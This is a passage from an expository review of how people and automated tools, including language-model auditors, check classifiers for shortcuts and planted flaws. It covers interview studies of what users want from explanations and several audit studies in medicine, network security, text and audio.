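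A pathologist who knows that a colleague diagnoses cancer on slight evidence can allow for that when she reads his report. She couldn't learn this about a network from heat maps, because two networks with different thresholds for calling cancer could highlight the same cells and still give different outputs.

The same researchers later wrote introductory materials to answer such questions. In *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) report that writing them changed the team's understanding of users' needs and led to fundamental changes in how it developed and assessed the model. The materials also affected the strategies of pathologists who used the model in a study. In *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) argue that too little is known about how to introduce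 AI to people without technical backgrounds, so they interviewed 12 health professionals and four students.

### Features a clinician would recognise

Clinicians in acute care have less time than pathologists and first ask for something different. For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Each imagined an unexpected warning from a model. In intensive care, the model predicted that a patient's heart was about to stop, and in the emergency department, it ranked a patient who looked well as high risk.

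All ten clinicians wanted to know which clinically relevant features the model used, both for the individual patient and for patients in general, and expected these features to fit current evidence-based practice. They saw explanations mainly as a way to help justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. Those in intensive care also wanted to see what change in the patient's condition had led to the warning.

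Tonekaboni and colleagues suggest leaving features out of an explanation if they don't affect what the clinician does next. Age, for instance, may not be worth highlighting if the follow-up is the same at every age. This makes sense on a ward but could mislead someone who has to approve the model. Jabbour and colleagues' biased model reported pneumonia in everyone aged 80 or over, and a display that left out age could hide that flaw.

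Developers get similar requests. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people, mostly data scientists, from 20 companies. One, who worked on a health-care model, had learned from a doctor that the display should include the five things doctors always look at, not a ranking of 200 features. That display would not show whether the model relied on something else. The law students in the bail experiment approved a flawed model for much the same reason.

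Another participant, the head of a consulting firm, read the rankings differently. He found that the most important features were usually banal, and that he started to learn something new at the fifth or sixth. He was looking for ideas that a business could use, but a reviewer checking a classifier for shortcuts might also benefit from looking further down the ranking.

### Which mistakes the classifier makes

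The Toronto clinicians overwhelmingly said that a model's overall accuracy was not enough. Figures such as sensitivity (the share of patients with a condition whom the model identifies) and specificity would matter when they first considered a tool. They would keep using it only if it continued to be right about their own patients.

Many of Hong and colleagues' participants also said that they couldn't rely on aggregate statistics alone to validate a model. One, a doctor who worked with a model for predicting deaths, wanted above all to prevent "catastrophic misclassification", such as a failure to treat a critically ill patient. That error counts the same in an accuracy figure as an unnecessary check on a healthy patient.

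Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, got a seemingly opposite result. They compiled questions that users might ask about an AI system, in nine categories including how the system works overall, why it gave a particular output, what data it learned from and how well it performs. They turned these into cards and discussed them with 20 user-experience and design practitioners at IBM, who ranked the cards by priority when time allowed. Questions about performance repeatedly ranked last, especially for users without a background in AI and for less critical decisions. Questions about why the system gave a particular output were often at the top.

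The designers' reasons help explain the result. They thought lay users would struggle to interpret an accuracy figure, that performance on real data might differ from the test result, and that a small improvement wouldn't save anyone the work of checking. Users instead needed to know whether the performance was good enough for a particular purpose and what kinds of mistakes to expect. One designer pointed out that doctors tolerate many false positives because a missed tumour can change a patient's life.

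So users may care a great deal about errors and still have little use for a single figure. Clear requests for errors broken down by subgroup are harder to find in these interviews. Some users of IBM's products wanted to know whether the training data included critical subgroups, but that question is about the data rather than the model's mistakes. The gap matters because a breakdown of errors by age could have exposed the bias in the pneumonia model.

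### False alarms and the decision to drop a tool

Security practitioners worry about the opposite error from the doctors. For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues recruited 18 practitioners between November 2021 and September 2022. The group included seven managers, three engineers and two front-line analysts, and worked with tools that label files, network traffic or websites as malicious or harmless. The team asked what influenced the choice of a tool, because security researchers commonly assume that a lack of explanations is the main obstacle to using machine learning for this work.

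| Factor in choosing a tool | Practitioners who named it |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness (correct classification) | 10 of 18 |
| Usability (including how easily they can understand outputs) | 10 of 18 |
| Efficiency (time, data and computing power) | 9 of 18 |
| Adaptability to a new environment | 5 of 18 |
| Resistance to deliberate attacks on the tool | 4 of 18 |

Mink and colleagues emphasise that most participants still saw effectiveness as a key factor, but just as many named usability. Better evidence of effectiveness's importance is that practitioners said they would give up a tool that produced too many false positives. One manager said that frustrated customers would "immediately throw it out". Participants were more tolerant of missed attacks, because they use several tools together and expect each one to miss some.

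False alarms matter so much in this job because harmless events far outnumber attacks. Suppose a network handles a million events a day, 100 of them malicious, and a classifier gets 99% of each kind right. It catches 99 attacks but raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 is real. A second classifier catches only 80 attacks but gets 99.99% of the harmless events right. It raises about 100 false alarms, so nearly half of its alarms are real. An analyst who has to investigate every alarm could reasonably prefer the second classifier, and explaining each of the first one's alarms would not make up for the difference.

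The practitioners did not dismiss explanations. Mink and colleagues described four kinds and asked about each.

| Explanation | Thought it would be helpful | Spoke of using it to check the model |
|---|---|---|
| Features that mattered most | 15 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| Model's confidence | 14 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| Similar past cases | 16 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| Relevant history of the file or address | 16 of 18 | 2 of 18 |

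The fewest practitioners would use the two most popular explanations to check the model. They wanted these explanations mainly to understand the attack, for example by learning what the same intruder did last time. Someone who asks for explanations may therefore have little interest in the classifier's logic.

This is a serious objection to judging tools mainly by their explanations, but it depends on how security teams work. They investigate alarms, so they soon learn which ones were false. A hospital's reviewer has to decide before she has any such experience, and a shortcut that gives the right answers at her hospital would not produce false alarms that could warn her.

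### Training data and known limits

According to the IBM designers, questions about training data come up mostly when people start using a system. Users want to know how large the sample was, whether it was biased, what was missing and whether the model will work in a new setting. Both the people who make decisions with a system and those responsible for quality control ask these questions.

The answers could be very useful to a reviewer. If a vendor disclosed that its X-rays came from two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates, she would have reason to suspect that the model recognised the hospital. She could then ask for separate results for each hospital before looking at any heat maps.

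More recent evidence suggests that people still want this kind of information. In *Beyond SHAP and Anchors*, Abba Omar, Gilles and colleagues (2025) draw on earlier design studies and their own research, including interviews with regulators, medical professionals and people with diabetes. They report that end users tend not to want detailed technical explanations, which they expect not to understand. Users care more about whether a model is involved at all, what data it uses and whether a third party has audited it. Asking for an audit means asking someone else to judge the model's logic, which is realistic for a patient but doesn't help the person who has to make that judgment.

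The Toronto clinicians also wanted to know when a model was likely to fail, for instance because it lacked part of a patient's history. They did not expect perfection, and would accept a less accurate model if they understood why it fell short.

They wanted a certainty score with each prediction too, partly so that the software could stay silent when it was unsure, because staff who get too many alerts start to ignore them. The IBM designers, however, repeatedly dismissed certainty scores because users couldn't tell what to do with them. The security practitioners disagreed among themselves. One manager would use the score to set a policy, such as manually investigating anything below 70%, while a researcher said that a score of 72% made security people nervous.

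A certainty score is easier to use if an organisation decides in advance what staff should do at each level, as that manager proposed. The score also has to be accurate, meaning that the model is right in about 90% of the cases it scores at 90%. Even an accurate score would not reveal a shortcut. A classifier that relies on a hospital tag could give every tagged X-ray a high score and be right about most of them until another hospital used it.

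### Comparisons with present practice

Domain users often judge a model against the way they already work. A senior emergency clinician in Toronto said staff would be nervous if the model departed from the current protocol and nobody knew why. The pathologists, too, wanted to know whether the network's standards were compatible with their own.

Security teams often already use rules that experts have written by hand. Six of the 18 practitioners thought that machine learning should not be used without other methods, and one said that rules could cover more than 90% of detection in industry. Practitioners often found a rule's output easier to understand than a model's, but complex rules could be hard to follow too. When a rule raised an unclear alarm, one manager's staff looked for the rule's author to ask what it meant. A surrogate made of rules could also be unclear, and there would be no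 author to ask.

These are mainly comparisons of reasoning, but a reviewer also needs to compare results. A classifier might use every feature in the hospital's protocol and still miss more pneumonias than the hospital's radiologists do. Another might depart from the protocol because it has found something useful, or because it has learned a shortcut. The emergency clinician was right to want an explanation for the departure, which justifies investigating the model but not yet rejecting it.

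Data scientists compare results all the time, usually between versions of a model. Many of Hong and colleagues' participants called this essential, but there seemed to be no established method or common set of tools for it. One team kept the data the same and changed only the model's settings. A hospital could do something similar by running its existing procedure and the new classifier on the same past patients.

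### Trying a changed case

Changing a feature and running the classifier again is a direct way to find out whether the classifier relies on that feature. Few people ask for this. Liao and colleagues identified 170 user questions in their interviews, but the designers mentioned only three about what would happen if a case were different, and they did not rank that category highly. The clinicians in Toronto found counterfactual explanations unhelpful for intensive care, where there is very little time to act and extra information can overload people.

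A user-experience researcher in Hong and colleagues' study thought that being able to change a case and question the model was more useful than seeing inside it. An IBM designer worked on a sales tool where LIME might explain a prediction that a pair of trousers would not sell by pointing to their boot cut. She wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have changed the prediction, and LIME's fixed explanation didn't answer that.

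Demand may be low because few people have seen such a feature. Liao and colleagues note that few commercial products offered one, and cite earlier work suggesting that people's requests change once they know about a new kind of explanation. Consistent with this, the bank practitioners who tried SuRE asked to change thresholds more often than its designers had expected.

Users' needs also depend on how much time they have. An experiment on the software is no use to a doctor whose patient may be about to have a cardiac arrest, but it is useful to a reviewer who has two weeks to reach a decision. If designers based a tool for reviewers on the intensive-care clinicians' preferences, they would leave out tests like DeGrave and colleagues' marker swaps.

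### When explanations disagree

Very few domain users ask how to tell whether an explanation is reliable. Data scientists are more likely to ask, because they see explanations change. Many of the data scientists Hong and colleagues interviewed had tried LIME and SHAP and were generally uneasy about them, mostly because the methods were unstable and opaque.

A principal data scientist in finance called LIME "highly volatile". His results changed with the features he included and with the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Because LIME alters each case at random, two runs can give different explanations of the same output. He got consistent results from SHAP but did not claim that consistency made SHAP good enough.

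Consistent results call for caution because a method can give the same misleading answer every time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that SHAP can give a score of zero to a feature that the model depends on. Stability is still worth checking because the check takes little effort. If a vendor runs LIME ten times on one loan application and the top feature is income in six runs and debt in four, the reviewer shouldn't base a decision on either.

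Disagreement between two methods is harder to interpret. LIME and SHAP calculate their scores differently, so they can disagree without either having made an error. It would be better to use the disagreement to decide what to test than to choose the method that is more familiar or whose answer looks more sensible. If one method ranks income first and the other ranks debt first, the reviewer can change each input in turn and see how the classifier responds. Several of the developers Okeson and colleagues interviewed used conflicting rankings in much this way.

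Domain users mostly mention reliability as a worry. One security engineer feared that a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. An analyst wanted the software to show any inconsistent signals behind its reasoning. Tonekaboni and colleagues recommend testing whether an explanation changes when the prediction does and stays the same when only irrelevant details of the design change. A developer could run that test before release. Giving users the result as a number might achieve less, since the doctors in Han and colleagues' experiment gave such a number too little weight.

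### What developers provide

Hong and colleagues found that persuading others in the organisation to trust a model often took priority over other reasons for explaining it. A few participants implied that including an explanation could reassure people as a sign of "due diligence", whether or not it explained any particular decision. A vendor could therefore satisfy a request for explanations without telling a reviewer anything useful.

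Abba Omar and colleagues tested what developers write when a policy requires them to explain a model to its users. The 124 participants were graduate students in a course on software engineering and machine learning; 29% had worked in industry as software engineers or data scientists. Each spent about eight hours on explanations for a hypothetical smartphone device that photographs the eye and grades diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by diabetes. They worked with a trained neural network, a set of eye images, and made-up patient ages and genders.

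Every student received a policy that asked for clear, accessible explanations in plain language. Some received a one-sentence version, while others received one that also listed specific requirements, such as describing the system's limitations and writing at an eighth-grade reading level. The researchers also varied the policy's stated purpose, then examined what each student produced.

| What the explanations included | Share of students |
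|---|---|
| A picture showing which parts of an eye image mattered | 98% |
| Some evidence of accuracy | 82% |
| How the training data was distributed by age, gender and severity | 61% |
| Some discussion of limitations | 31% |
| Results by subgroup | 21% |
| Language that people without technical training could follow | 2% |

The students were best at providing what standard software produces automatically. Many of their pictures had no guidance on how to read them, and one student printed the SHAP scores for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Some students included a table showing that the model was less reliable for certain groups, but did not tell health workers to take extra care with those patients.

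The longer policy made little difference. Students who received it were significantly more likely to explain how to report problems and what had been done about the device's limitations, but few students did either. The longer policy did not make their language clearer. Of the 31 students who claimed to offer evidence that their text was accessible, the researchers agreed with two. The policy's purpose had no significant effect on compliance.

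Professional developers with access to doctors might do better than students doing homework. The researchers also judged for themselves whether the explanations were clear and did not test them on nurses or patients. But they considered so few of the explanations clear that a somewhat more generous standard would probably not change the conclusion.

Their commercial example, a retinopathy screening system, is no more encouraging. The vendor advertised accuracy of 89% to 94% for desktop and handheld cameras, and disclosed nothing else about how the model behaved overall. For each patient, the system reported a yes-or-no result, the input data, an image quality rating and a disclaimer. A clinic could not tell from this whether the model missed more disease in older patients or what data it was trained on. The vendor gave no results by subgroup, which 21% of the students had reported. One product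 can't establish what the whole industry does, though, and a vendor may tell regulators more than customers.

### What people's requests cannot show

Interviewers often stop recruiting at saturation, the point when new conversations raise no new themes. Tonekaboni and colleagues reached it with ten clinicians, and Mink and colleagues with 18 practitioners. Similar people would then probably add little to the list of themes, but the list may still leave out things they need. The Toronto clinicians all worked at one hospital, and most already knew a fair amount about machine learning in medicine. Liao and colleagues interviewed designers instead of end users, so their rankings show what designers believe users want.

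What users ask for also depends on what the interviewer offers. The security practitioners commented on four kinds of explanation because the researchers had described those four. An interviewee is unlikely to ask how closely a surrogate matches the classifier on the classifier's errors, or to ask for proof that removing a hospital tag changes a model's output, without already knowing that such checks exist.

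People may also ask for information that doesn't help them. Fifteen of the 18 security practitioners thought highlighted features would be useful, and the Toronto clinicians thought it crucial to know which features were important. Yet when Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians heat maps of the regions a biased model had relied on, the maps did not significantly reduce the harm to their diagnoses. Ward clinicians may be able to use a list of named features better than a heat map, but what they say in interviews isn't evidence that they can.

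An experiment could test whether the information users ask for helps them judge a classifier. Researchers could give reviewers a mix of sound and flawed classifiers, all with the same accuracy. Some reviewers would see only the accuracy figure and heat maps. Others would also see one item that users have asked for, such as the origin of the training data. If the item helps, these reviewers should reject more of the flawed classifiers without rejecting more of the sound ones. The same design could test items that hardly anyone requests, such as results by subgroup or a way to change a case and run the classifier again.

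## Completed audits by experts and by language models

Some researchers have already noticed something suspicious in a display of a published classifier's logic and then proved that the classifier was faulty. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) did this for models that sort network traffic, for example into attacks and harmless use. Their tool, Trustee, fits a small decision tree to a classifier's outputs and adds a "trust report" on the features in the tree.

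### How Trustee builds its tree

Trustee tries to overcome two known weaknesses of tree surrogates, their size and their instability:

1. Run the classifier on its training data and record the outputs.
2. Fit a tree to part of a random sample (the developers suggest sampling 30% of the cases). Test it on the rest of the sample, and add extra copies of the cases where it disagrees with the classifier, so that later trees see more of them.
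3. Repeat step 2, for example 50 times, and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
4. Cut that tree down to the few branches that cover the most cases. Ten is the suggested starting point.
5. Do all of this about ten times, and output the tree that agrees most often with the others.

Step 5 guards against an unlucky sample. When the team ran the procedure 50 times without that step, most trees agreed closely, but a few matched the others on only about 80% of cases.

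The trust report shows how many cases follow each branch and how the values of each important feature differ between classes. A reader can look for three signs of trouble. If a few features sort most cases, the model may have learned a shortcut, or the task may just be easy. If accuracy barely changes when developers remove the top feature and retrain, the data probably contain several spurious correlations. If the feature values look unlike real traffic, the model may fail outside the test set. Jacobs and colleagues stress that someone who knows networks has to investigate, because the report can't diagnose a fault by itself.

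### From the top question to a failed test

One of the audited models was a random forest trained on CIC-IDS-2017, a public dataset of harmless traffic and 13 kinds of attack. Several research teams had reported scores above 99% on it. One of the attacks is Heartbleed, in which an attacker sends a server a short message with a stated length much larger than its real one. A vulnerable server replies with a message of the stated length, filled with whatever is in its memory.

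Trustee's full tree for the forest had 899 nodes. The version cut down to three branches first tested whether the largest packet from the server was longer than about 12,000 bytes. That test alone separated all the Heartbleed cases from everything else.

Heartbleed produces oversized replies, so a network expert could easily have approved the model at this point. Jacobs and colleagues instead removed the feature and looked for the next most important one, which was the total time between the server's packets. It also separated the Heartbleed cases almost perfectly. They then went back to the raw recordings and found that the attack connections had stayed open from one malicious message to the next, which made every Heartbleed case in the data an unusually long connection.

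To test whether the forest depended on this, the team generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same software but closed the connection after each reply. The packets were as large as before, but the total time between them was much shorter. The forest detected none of the 1,000 attacks. It had a perfect score for Heartbleed on the original data, but that test set contained only three Heartbleed examples.

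The new attacks also showed that the tree's top question did not accurately describe what the forest needed to detect an attack. They still had oversized packets, so that question should have sorted them correctly, but the forest missed them all. Even so, the tree had helped the researchers look in the right place.

A second audit examined a neural network that used the first 784 bytes of each recording to tell whether traffic came from a virtual private network (VPN). Its developers had reported near-perfect results. Trustee imitated the network perfectly with a decision tree of three questions about three bytes. Those bytes had no meaningful connection to the task. Most of the VPN recordings lacked a header that all the non-VPN recordings had, so the same position held different information in the two classes.

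The team then changed those three bytes in the VPN recordings to look like the other class. According to the tree, the network should have got every VPN recording wrong, but its average F1 score, which combines the share of correct alarms with the share of cases found, stayed at 0.955. The score fell to 0.398, about as good as a coin toss, only when the researchers scrambled the first 128 bytes. The network had many shortcuts, and the tree showed one set of them. The tree, a surrogate with 100% fidelity, had correctly suggested that the network used irrelevant bytes but overstated how much the network depended on those three.

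Another model with this kind of fault had an F1 score of 0.999 on CIC-IDS-2017, but when the team tried it on traffic from a university campus, it found none of 1,344 denial-of-service attempts. Its tree began with a number in each packet that reflects the sender's operating system and distance. The attacks in the dataset came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside, so the model could use this number to tell them apart, much as the pneumonia network used the hospital.

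### Why these audits give no success rate

Jacobs and colleagues used Trustee to audit seven published models and found a confirmed or likely problem in each. These audits show that a skilled team can use Trustee to find real faults, but not how often a team would succeed.

Calculating a success rate requires knowing how many faults the models have, and nobody knows that for a published model. The auditors would also need sound models for comparison, and nobody had established that any of these seven was sound. The team chose the seven because their code and data were public, and says they don't represent the field.

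The people who built the tool also carried out the audits. No network operators took part, and the paper leaves studies with them to future work. DeGrave and colleagues' audit of COVID-19 detectors has the same limits, since experienced researchers found particular faults using methods they chose themselves. A hospital can learn from such cases which tests to run, but not how likely its own staff are to find faults.

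### A blinded test on stroke models

Planting the flaws solves the counting problem, as it did in the experiments with human participants. Liu and Yang applied the same design to an automated auditor in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (November 2026). They used records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in the 1990s. They trained models on the earlier patients, using 25 clinical variables such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness, to predict either death within six months or the combined outcome of death or dependency at six months.

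For each of the two outcomes, they trained four kinds of model: a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine (a type of generalised additive model), a set of boosted decision trees and a neural network. They kept these eight models clean and made three flawed copies of each, for a total of 32.

The flaws changed the models' log-odds, the scale on which these models add up the evidence for an outcome. Lowering the log-odds by 1.0 turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%, so most of the flaws were large. To reverse a risk factor, the researchers used this formula:

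new log-odds = old log-odds − 2 × (old log-odds − log-odds with the factor set to normal)

If drowsiness used to raise a patient's log-odds by 0.8, it now lowers them by 0.8.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI. It could write code that sent invented patients to a stroke model and returned the predictions, but it couldn't see the model's internal numbers. It audited each of the 32 models three times, in separate sessions that took a median of 16 minutes. Its task was to write a formula that imitated the model, a list of problems and a list of unexpected relationships. The prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for but didn't mention planted flaws. Liu and Yang fixed the scoring rules before the first session and had a program apply them. They also checked the records of every session for attempts to look inside the tool, and found none in these 96 sessions.

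For comparison, they wrote a conventional script to search for the same three kinds of flaw.

| Planted flaw | Example | Sessions in which GPT-6 Astra found it | Models in which the script found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk too low for a subgroup | Women who had lost half their field of vision | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Reversed risk factor | Drowsiness lowers the predicted risk | 21 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
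| Implausible step | Risk of death jumps when a patient enters the trial more than 24 hours after the stroke | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |

GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 sessions, or 96%. The three sessions on each audited model always agreed, so the evidence amounts to 23 successes out of 24, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversals. It listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful sessions.

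The script's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because its developers knew what kinds of flaw they had planted and gave it a list of established risk factors, which GPT-6 Astra had to supply from its own knowledge. A script like this may still be enough for a hospital that knows which faults to look for. A language model would be more useful if it could find kinds of fault that nobody had anticipated, but the test did not examine this.

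### What went wrong in the longer lists

GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 reports by querying the stroke models, and 655 of those reports (60%) failed the check. The two had expected at most 10% to fail.

To pass, a reported step or subgroup had to change the model's log-odds by at least 0.25 on average (enough to turn a risk of 50% into 56%). A reversed risk factor had to point the wrong way on average. When Liu and Yang read the replies, they found that most reports described something narrower, such as a small jump at one age or an effect in one type of patient. They then sorted the failures again:

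| Result of the check | Reports | Share of the 1,089 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Failed: real on average, but under 0.25 | 412 | 38% |
| Failed: true for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Failed: not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

On this reading, about one report in seven described something that Liu and Yang couldn't find in the model, and most of the other failures were real but trivial. This is a fair account of the replies, but the researchers set the new categories and their limits after seeing the results, so the 60% remains the main finding.

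Sessions on logistic regressions averaged 1.5 reported problems, and sessions on explainable boosting machines averaged 22.5. The predictions of boosting machines and boosted trees change in steps, so there are always many small jumps to report.

In 21 of the 24 sessions on clean models, meaning those with no planted flaw, GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem. A hospital that rejected every model with a listed problem would therefore reject almost all the clean ones. Some of these models may have natural faults worth fixing, but the first problem listed passed the check in only six of those 21 sessions, and in 11 it wasn't in the model at all.

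A reviewer could test each item on such a list against the model, starting at the top. Liu and Yang recommend having a program run these tests before anyone reads the list. The tests need only the model's predictions for invented patients, so the hospital wouldn't have to wait for real outcomes.

### A formula with 128 terms

GPT-6 Astra wrote surrogate formulas that closely imitated the models' log-odds, with a mean R² of 0.976, where 1 would be an exact match. A simpler formula that the researchers fitted themselves reached 0.959. GPT-6 Astra's formula was closer for 28 of the 32 models.

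But its formulas had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 in the researchers' version. To give an invented example, a typical term might add 0.03 for every year of age above 70 and nothing below it. About 25 of the 128 terms multiplied two variables together. Nobody tested whether a person could read one of these formulas. The bank practitioners who tried SuRE seldom reasoned about more than two conditions at once, so a doctor seems unlikely to spot a reversed risk factor among 128 terms. Liu and Yang describe the formula as something to test rather than something a clinician could understand at a glance.

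Faithful formulas also don't show which of a model's patterns are spurious. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 relationships in the clean models that were not established medical knowledge. Liu and Yang tested them on patients who had joined the trial later, and 68 (11%) held up, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of variables. When they first dropped the relationships that failed a test on the earlier patients, 33% of the rest held up. An ordinary statistical search did about as well after the same step, at 30%. So a reviewer who learns of a surprising pattern should usually suspect noise, even if the pattern really is in the model.

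The test covered one public dataset and one language model, and all the variables had names. A query tool can change "drowsy" from yes to no in a stroke record, but a reviewer of X-rays would have to think of the metal token before she could edit it out. Liu and Yang also added the flaws to finished models instead of letting the models learn them from biased data. A learned shortcut may be weaker or mixed with legitimate features, which would make it harder to find.

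### Software that names candidate shortcuts

Two other systems from 2026 look for shortcuts that models have learned from their training data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) works on text classifiers. In its main example, the classifier decides whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, "never" is a common sign of a contradiction, although a sentence can contain "never" without contradicting anything.

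UNMASK gets from the data to a tested shortcut in four stages:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. The software runs the code on the data and keeps the patterns that are linked to a label in two separate samples.
3. It checks whether the classifier chooses that label too often in cases where the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
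4. A language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, and a second language model checks the result. If the classifier's probability for the suspected label drops enough, UNMASK counts the pattern as a shortcut.

It selected ten patterns and confirmed nine of them as shortcuts in BERT and six in RoBERTa, two older language models trained for the task. One of the ten was the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of a contradiction were ten times higher when this combination was present, so a reviewer who looked only at the training data would have concluded that both models relied on it, but neither did.

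UNMASK makes these decisions on its own, which is a weakness when the question is whether a feature is legitimate. In a classifier for toxic comments, it confirmed ten patterns, including mentions of particular demographic groups and derogatory language. Treating the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity is an obvious fault, but derogatory language is a reasonable sign that many reviewers would want the classifier to use. The stage 4 test shows that the model responds to a pattern, but someone still has to decide whether it should.

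The rewritten texts are also imperfect. In a check of 100, 94 still had the correct label. An edit can change more than the target pattern, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat the measured drop as an upper limit on each pattern's own effect. UNMASK also can't find shortcuts that simple code can't express, such as a writing style.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, leave the judgement to people. Their software silences short stretches of a recording to find out which ones affect the classifier's output, and keeps the tenth that affect it most. Six language models that accept audio describe these fragments. Another language model picks out descriptions that recur for a class, and a description is kept if at least three of the six models produced it.

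To test the software, the team trained five classifiers, each on a target sound paired with a background sound that could serve as a shortcut. For example, every applause clip in one training set also contained laughter. Four of the five did significantly worse on their target sound without the background, so the team counted them as having learned the shortcut.

| Target and background | Shortcut learned? | Descriptions that survived |
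|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | Yes | Laughter, applause |
| Car and male speech | Yes | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid and female speech | Yes | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird and wind | Yes | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog and clock | No | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

A reviewer can easily see three of the four shortcuts from the lists. For the fourth, in the bird classifier, the reviewer would have to guess that "continuous sound" meant wind, or listen to the fragments. Only one of the six language models identified the wind, so the rule that three must agree removed the right answer.

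Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, meaning that the software never named a planted background sound that the classifier had not learned to use. A reviewer might still consider some of the software's descriptions false alarms. For an applause classifier trained without laughter, the surviving descriptions were "beep", "applause", "crowd noise" and "explosion". The beeps were probably fragments of music that the software had cut short, and the explosions were applause that the language models had misheard. A reviewer would have to work this out before deciding whether the classifier was reliable. The study had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how many would succeed.

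### When people check a language model's findings

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) studied how people judge an AI assistant's findings when auditing an online shopping assistant. The shopping assistant writes answers instead of sorting cases into classes, so the auditors looked for bad answers rather than features behind a decision. But they still had to decide whether to accept a finding that software had prepared for them.

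Park and colleagues divided the work according to how much human judgement each step needed. One AI tool suggested questions to put to the shopping assistant, and the auditor chose which to send. The auditor read the answers without help. Then a second tool flagged possible failures for the auditor to confirm or dismiss, and a third drafted a report for the auditor to edit. The 71 auditors were students on one university course, and most had never done this kind of work. Each spent 12 minutes with the AI tools and 12 minutes without them, and about half used the tools first.

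With the tools, the average auditor's success rate in provoking a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and auditors tried a wider range of approaches. The questions they wrote themselves also provoked failures more often with the tools (12.9%, compared with 4.4%), perhaps because the suggestions had given them ideas. But some auditors said the suggestions narrowed their thinking, and one noticed that they had started writing in the same style.

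The results for auditors' judgement are less encouraging. The second tool flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges. Auditors recorded the same type of failure as the tool in 264 of those 275, and the same severity in 222. They submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged. One student said that when working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

High agreement would be fine if the tool was usually right. Its accuracy is uncertain because the study had no planted failures, but by the study's main measure only 51 of the 310 questions caused a failure. This suggests that many of the 275 flags were false alarms, and several students complained that the tool flagged harmless answers. Auditors also rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical in severity with the tools and 14% without. The difference may be partly because the failures were worse and partly because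 auditors repeated the tool's assessments.

Students with 12 minutes and no stake in the result had little reason to argue with a plausible draft. A hospital's reviewer would have more reason, but she would face the same temptation if GPT-6 Astra gave her a list of 20 problems with a formula attached. One remedy would be to have her record her own verdict before she sees the tool's. (The study didn't try this.)

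Park and colleagues then interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems for online retail. Before acting on a finding, the practitioners wanted to know what the audit had covered, how the auditor had produced the finding, and whether the same question would still cause a failure after a fix. They also wanted to evaluate the auditing tools. These requests would suit an audit of a classifier too, because a report of no problems means little unless the reviewer knows which subgroups and features the auditor tested.

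### Language models in place of participants

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have replaced the participants with language models. In a common test of explanations called simulatability, participants study some of a classifier's outputs with explanations, then predict its outputs for new cases. If the explanations help them understand the classifier, their predictions should improve. ConSim, a method from 2025, uses a language model to make these predictions.

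In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended the ConSim experiments with four language models as simulated participants. They tested three kinds of explanation (concepts, word attributions and written reasons) on text classifiers. Explanations usually improved the participants' predictions, but only slightly, and with one of the four models the pattern reversed.

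The likely reason is that a simulator can do the classifier's task itself. When asked whether a classifier will call a film review positive, it can judge the review without using the explanation. The researchers had guarded against this by choosing test cases so that the classifier was wrong in half of them. A simulator that always gave the correct label would match the classifier only 50% of the time.

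Yet on several datasets, simulators scored above 70% when they had seen nothing but a description of the task and the names of the classes. To reach 70%, a simulator that matches all the classifier's correct outputs must also match 40% of its errors:

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%

Simulators therefore made many of the same mistakes as the classifiers even without information about the classifiers, so explanations could add little. In one task with short biographies, a sensible explanation linked "dentist" to words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while a poor one listed "professor" and "scholarship". Simulators averaged 0.712 with both explanation methods.

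One version of ConSim hides the class names, so a simulator sees "Class 0" instead of "surgeon" and cannot answer directly. Poché and colleagues tested a fake explanation that only matched each label to its real class name. It contained no information about how the classifier worked, yet it outscored every genuine concept-based method. A high score in this version may therefore mean only that an explanation revealed the hidden names.

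The results don't prove that simulators ignore explanations. The improvements were clearest on a difficult task, telling apart emotions such as anger and annoyance, where a simulator couldn't rely as much on its own answer. Poché and colleagues recommend testing more cases the classifier got wrong, using several language models, and always including the fake explanation for comparison.

Human participants who know the subject can bypass an explanation in the same way. But even a perfect simulator would not show whether a hospital should use the model. It could get a perfect score by learning to predict "pneumonia" for every X-ray with a metal token in the corner.
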